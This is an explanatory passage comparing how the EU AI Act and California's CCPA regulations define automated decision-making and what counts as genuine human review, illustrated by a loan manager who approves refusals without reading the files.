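The EU and California apply different tests to a spreadsheet because their laws have different purposes. The AI Act covers developing and selling AI systems as well as using them, so its definition depends only on the tool and can be applied before anyone knows which manager will read the output. California's law is concerned with whether a person has dealt with an applicant's case, so its test depends only on what the people do.

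California's definition also leaves some cases unclear. In *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations*, the law firm Wyrick Robbins asks how replacing human decision-making differs from substantially replacing it, and whether "replace" covers a decision that a machine has made from the start. A new online lender that had never employed loan officers might argue that it had replaced nobody. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rules, but the wording gives it some support.

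The three conditions amount to a reflection criterion for people. Suppose a manager approves 200 refusals in ten minutes without opening the files. He may understand the scores and be free to overrule them, but he hasn't reviewed and analysed anything, so his approval doesn't count as human involvement. Being able to reflect is not enough, because the rules require him to do so for each application.

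The conditions don't require the manager to disagree with the machine. If he reads all 200 files properly and confirms every refusal, he meets them. A regulator could check his training, the time he spent and the files he opened. None of these would prove that he had weighed each applicant's circumstances, but they would be enough to catch a manager who spent three seconds on each file.
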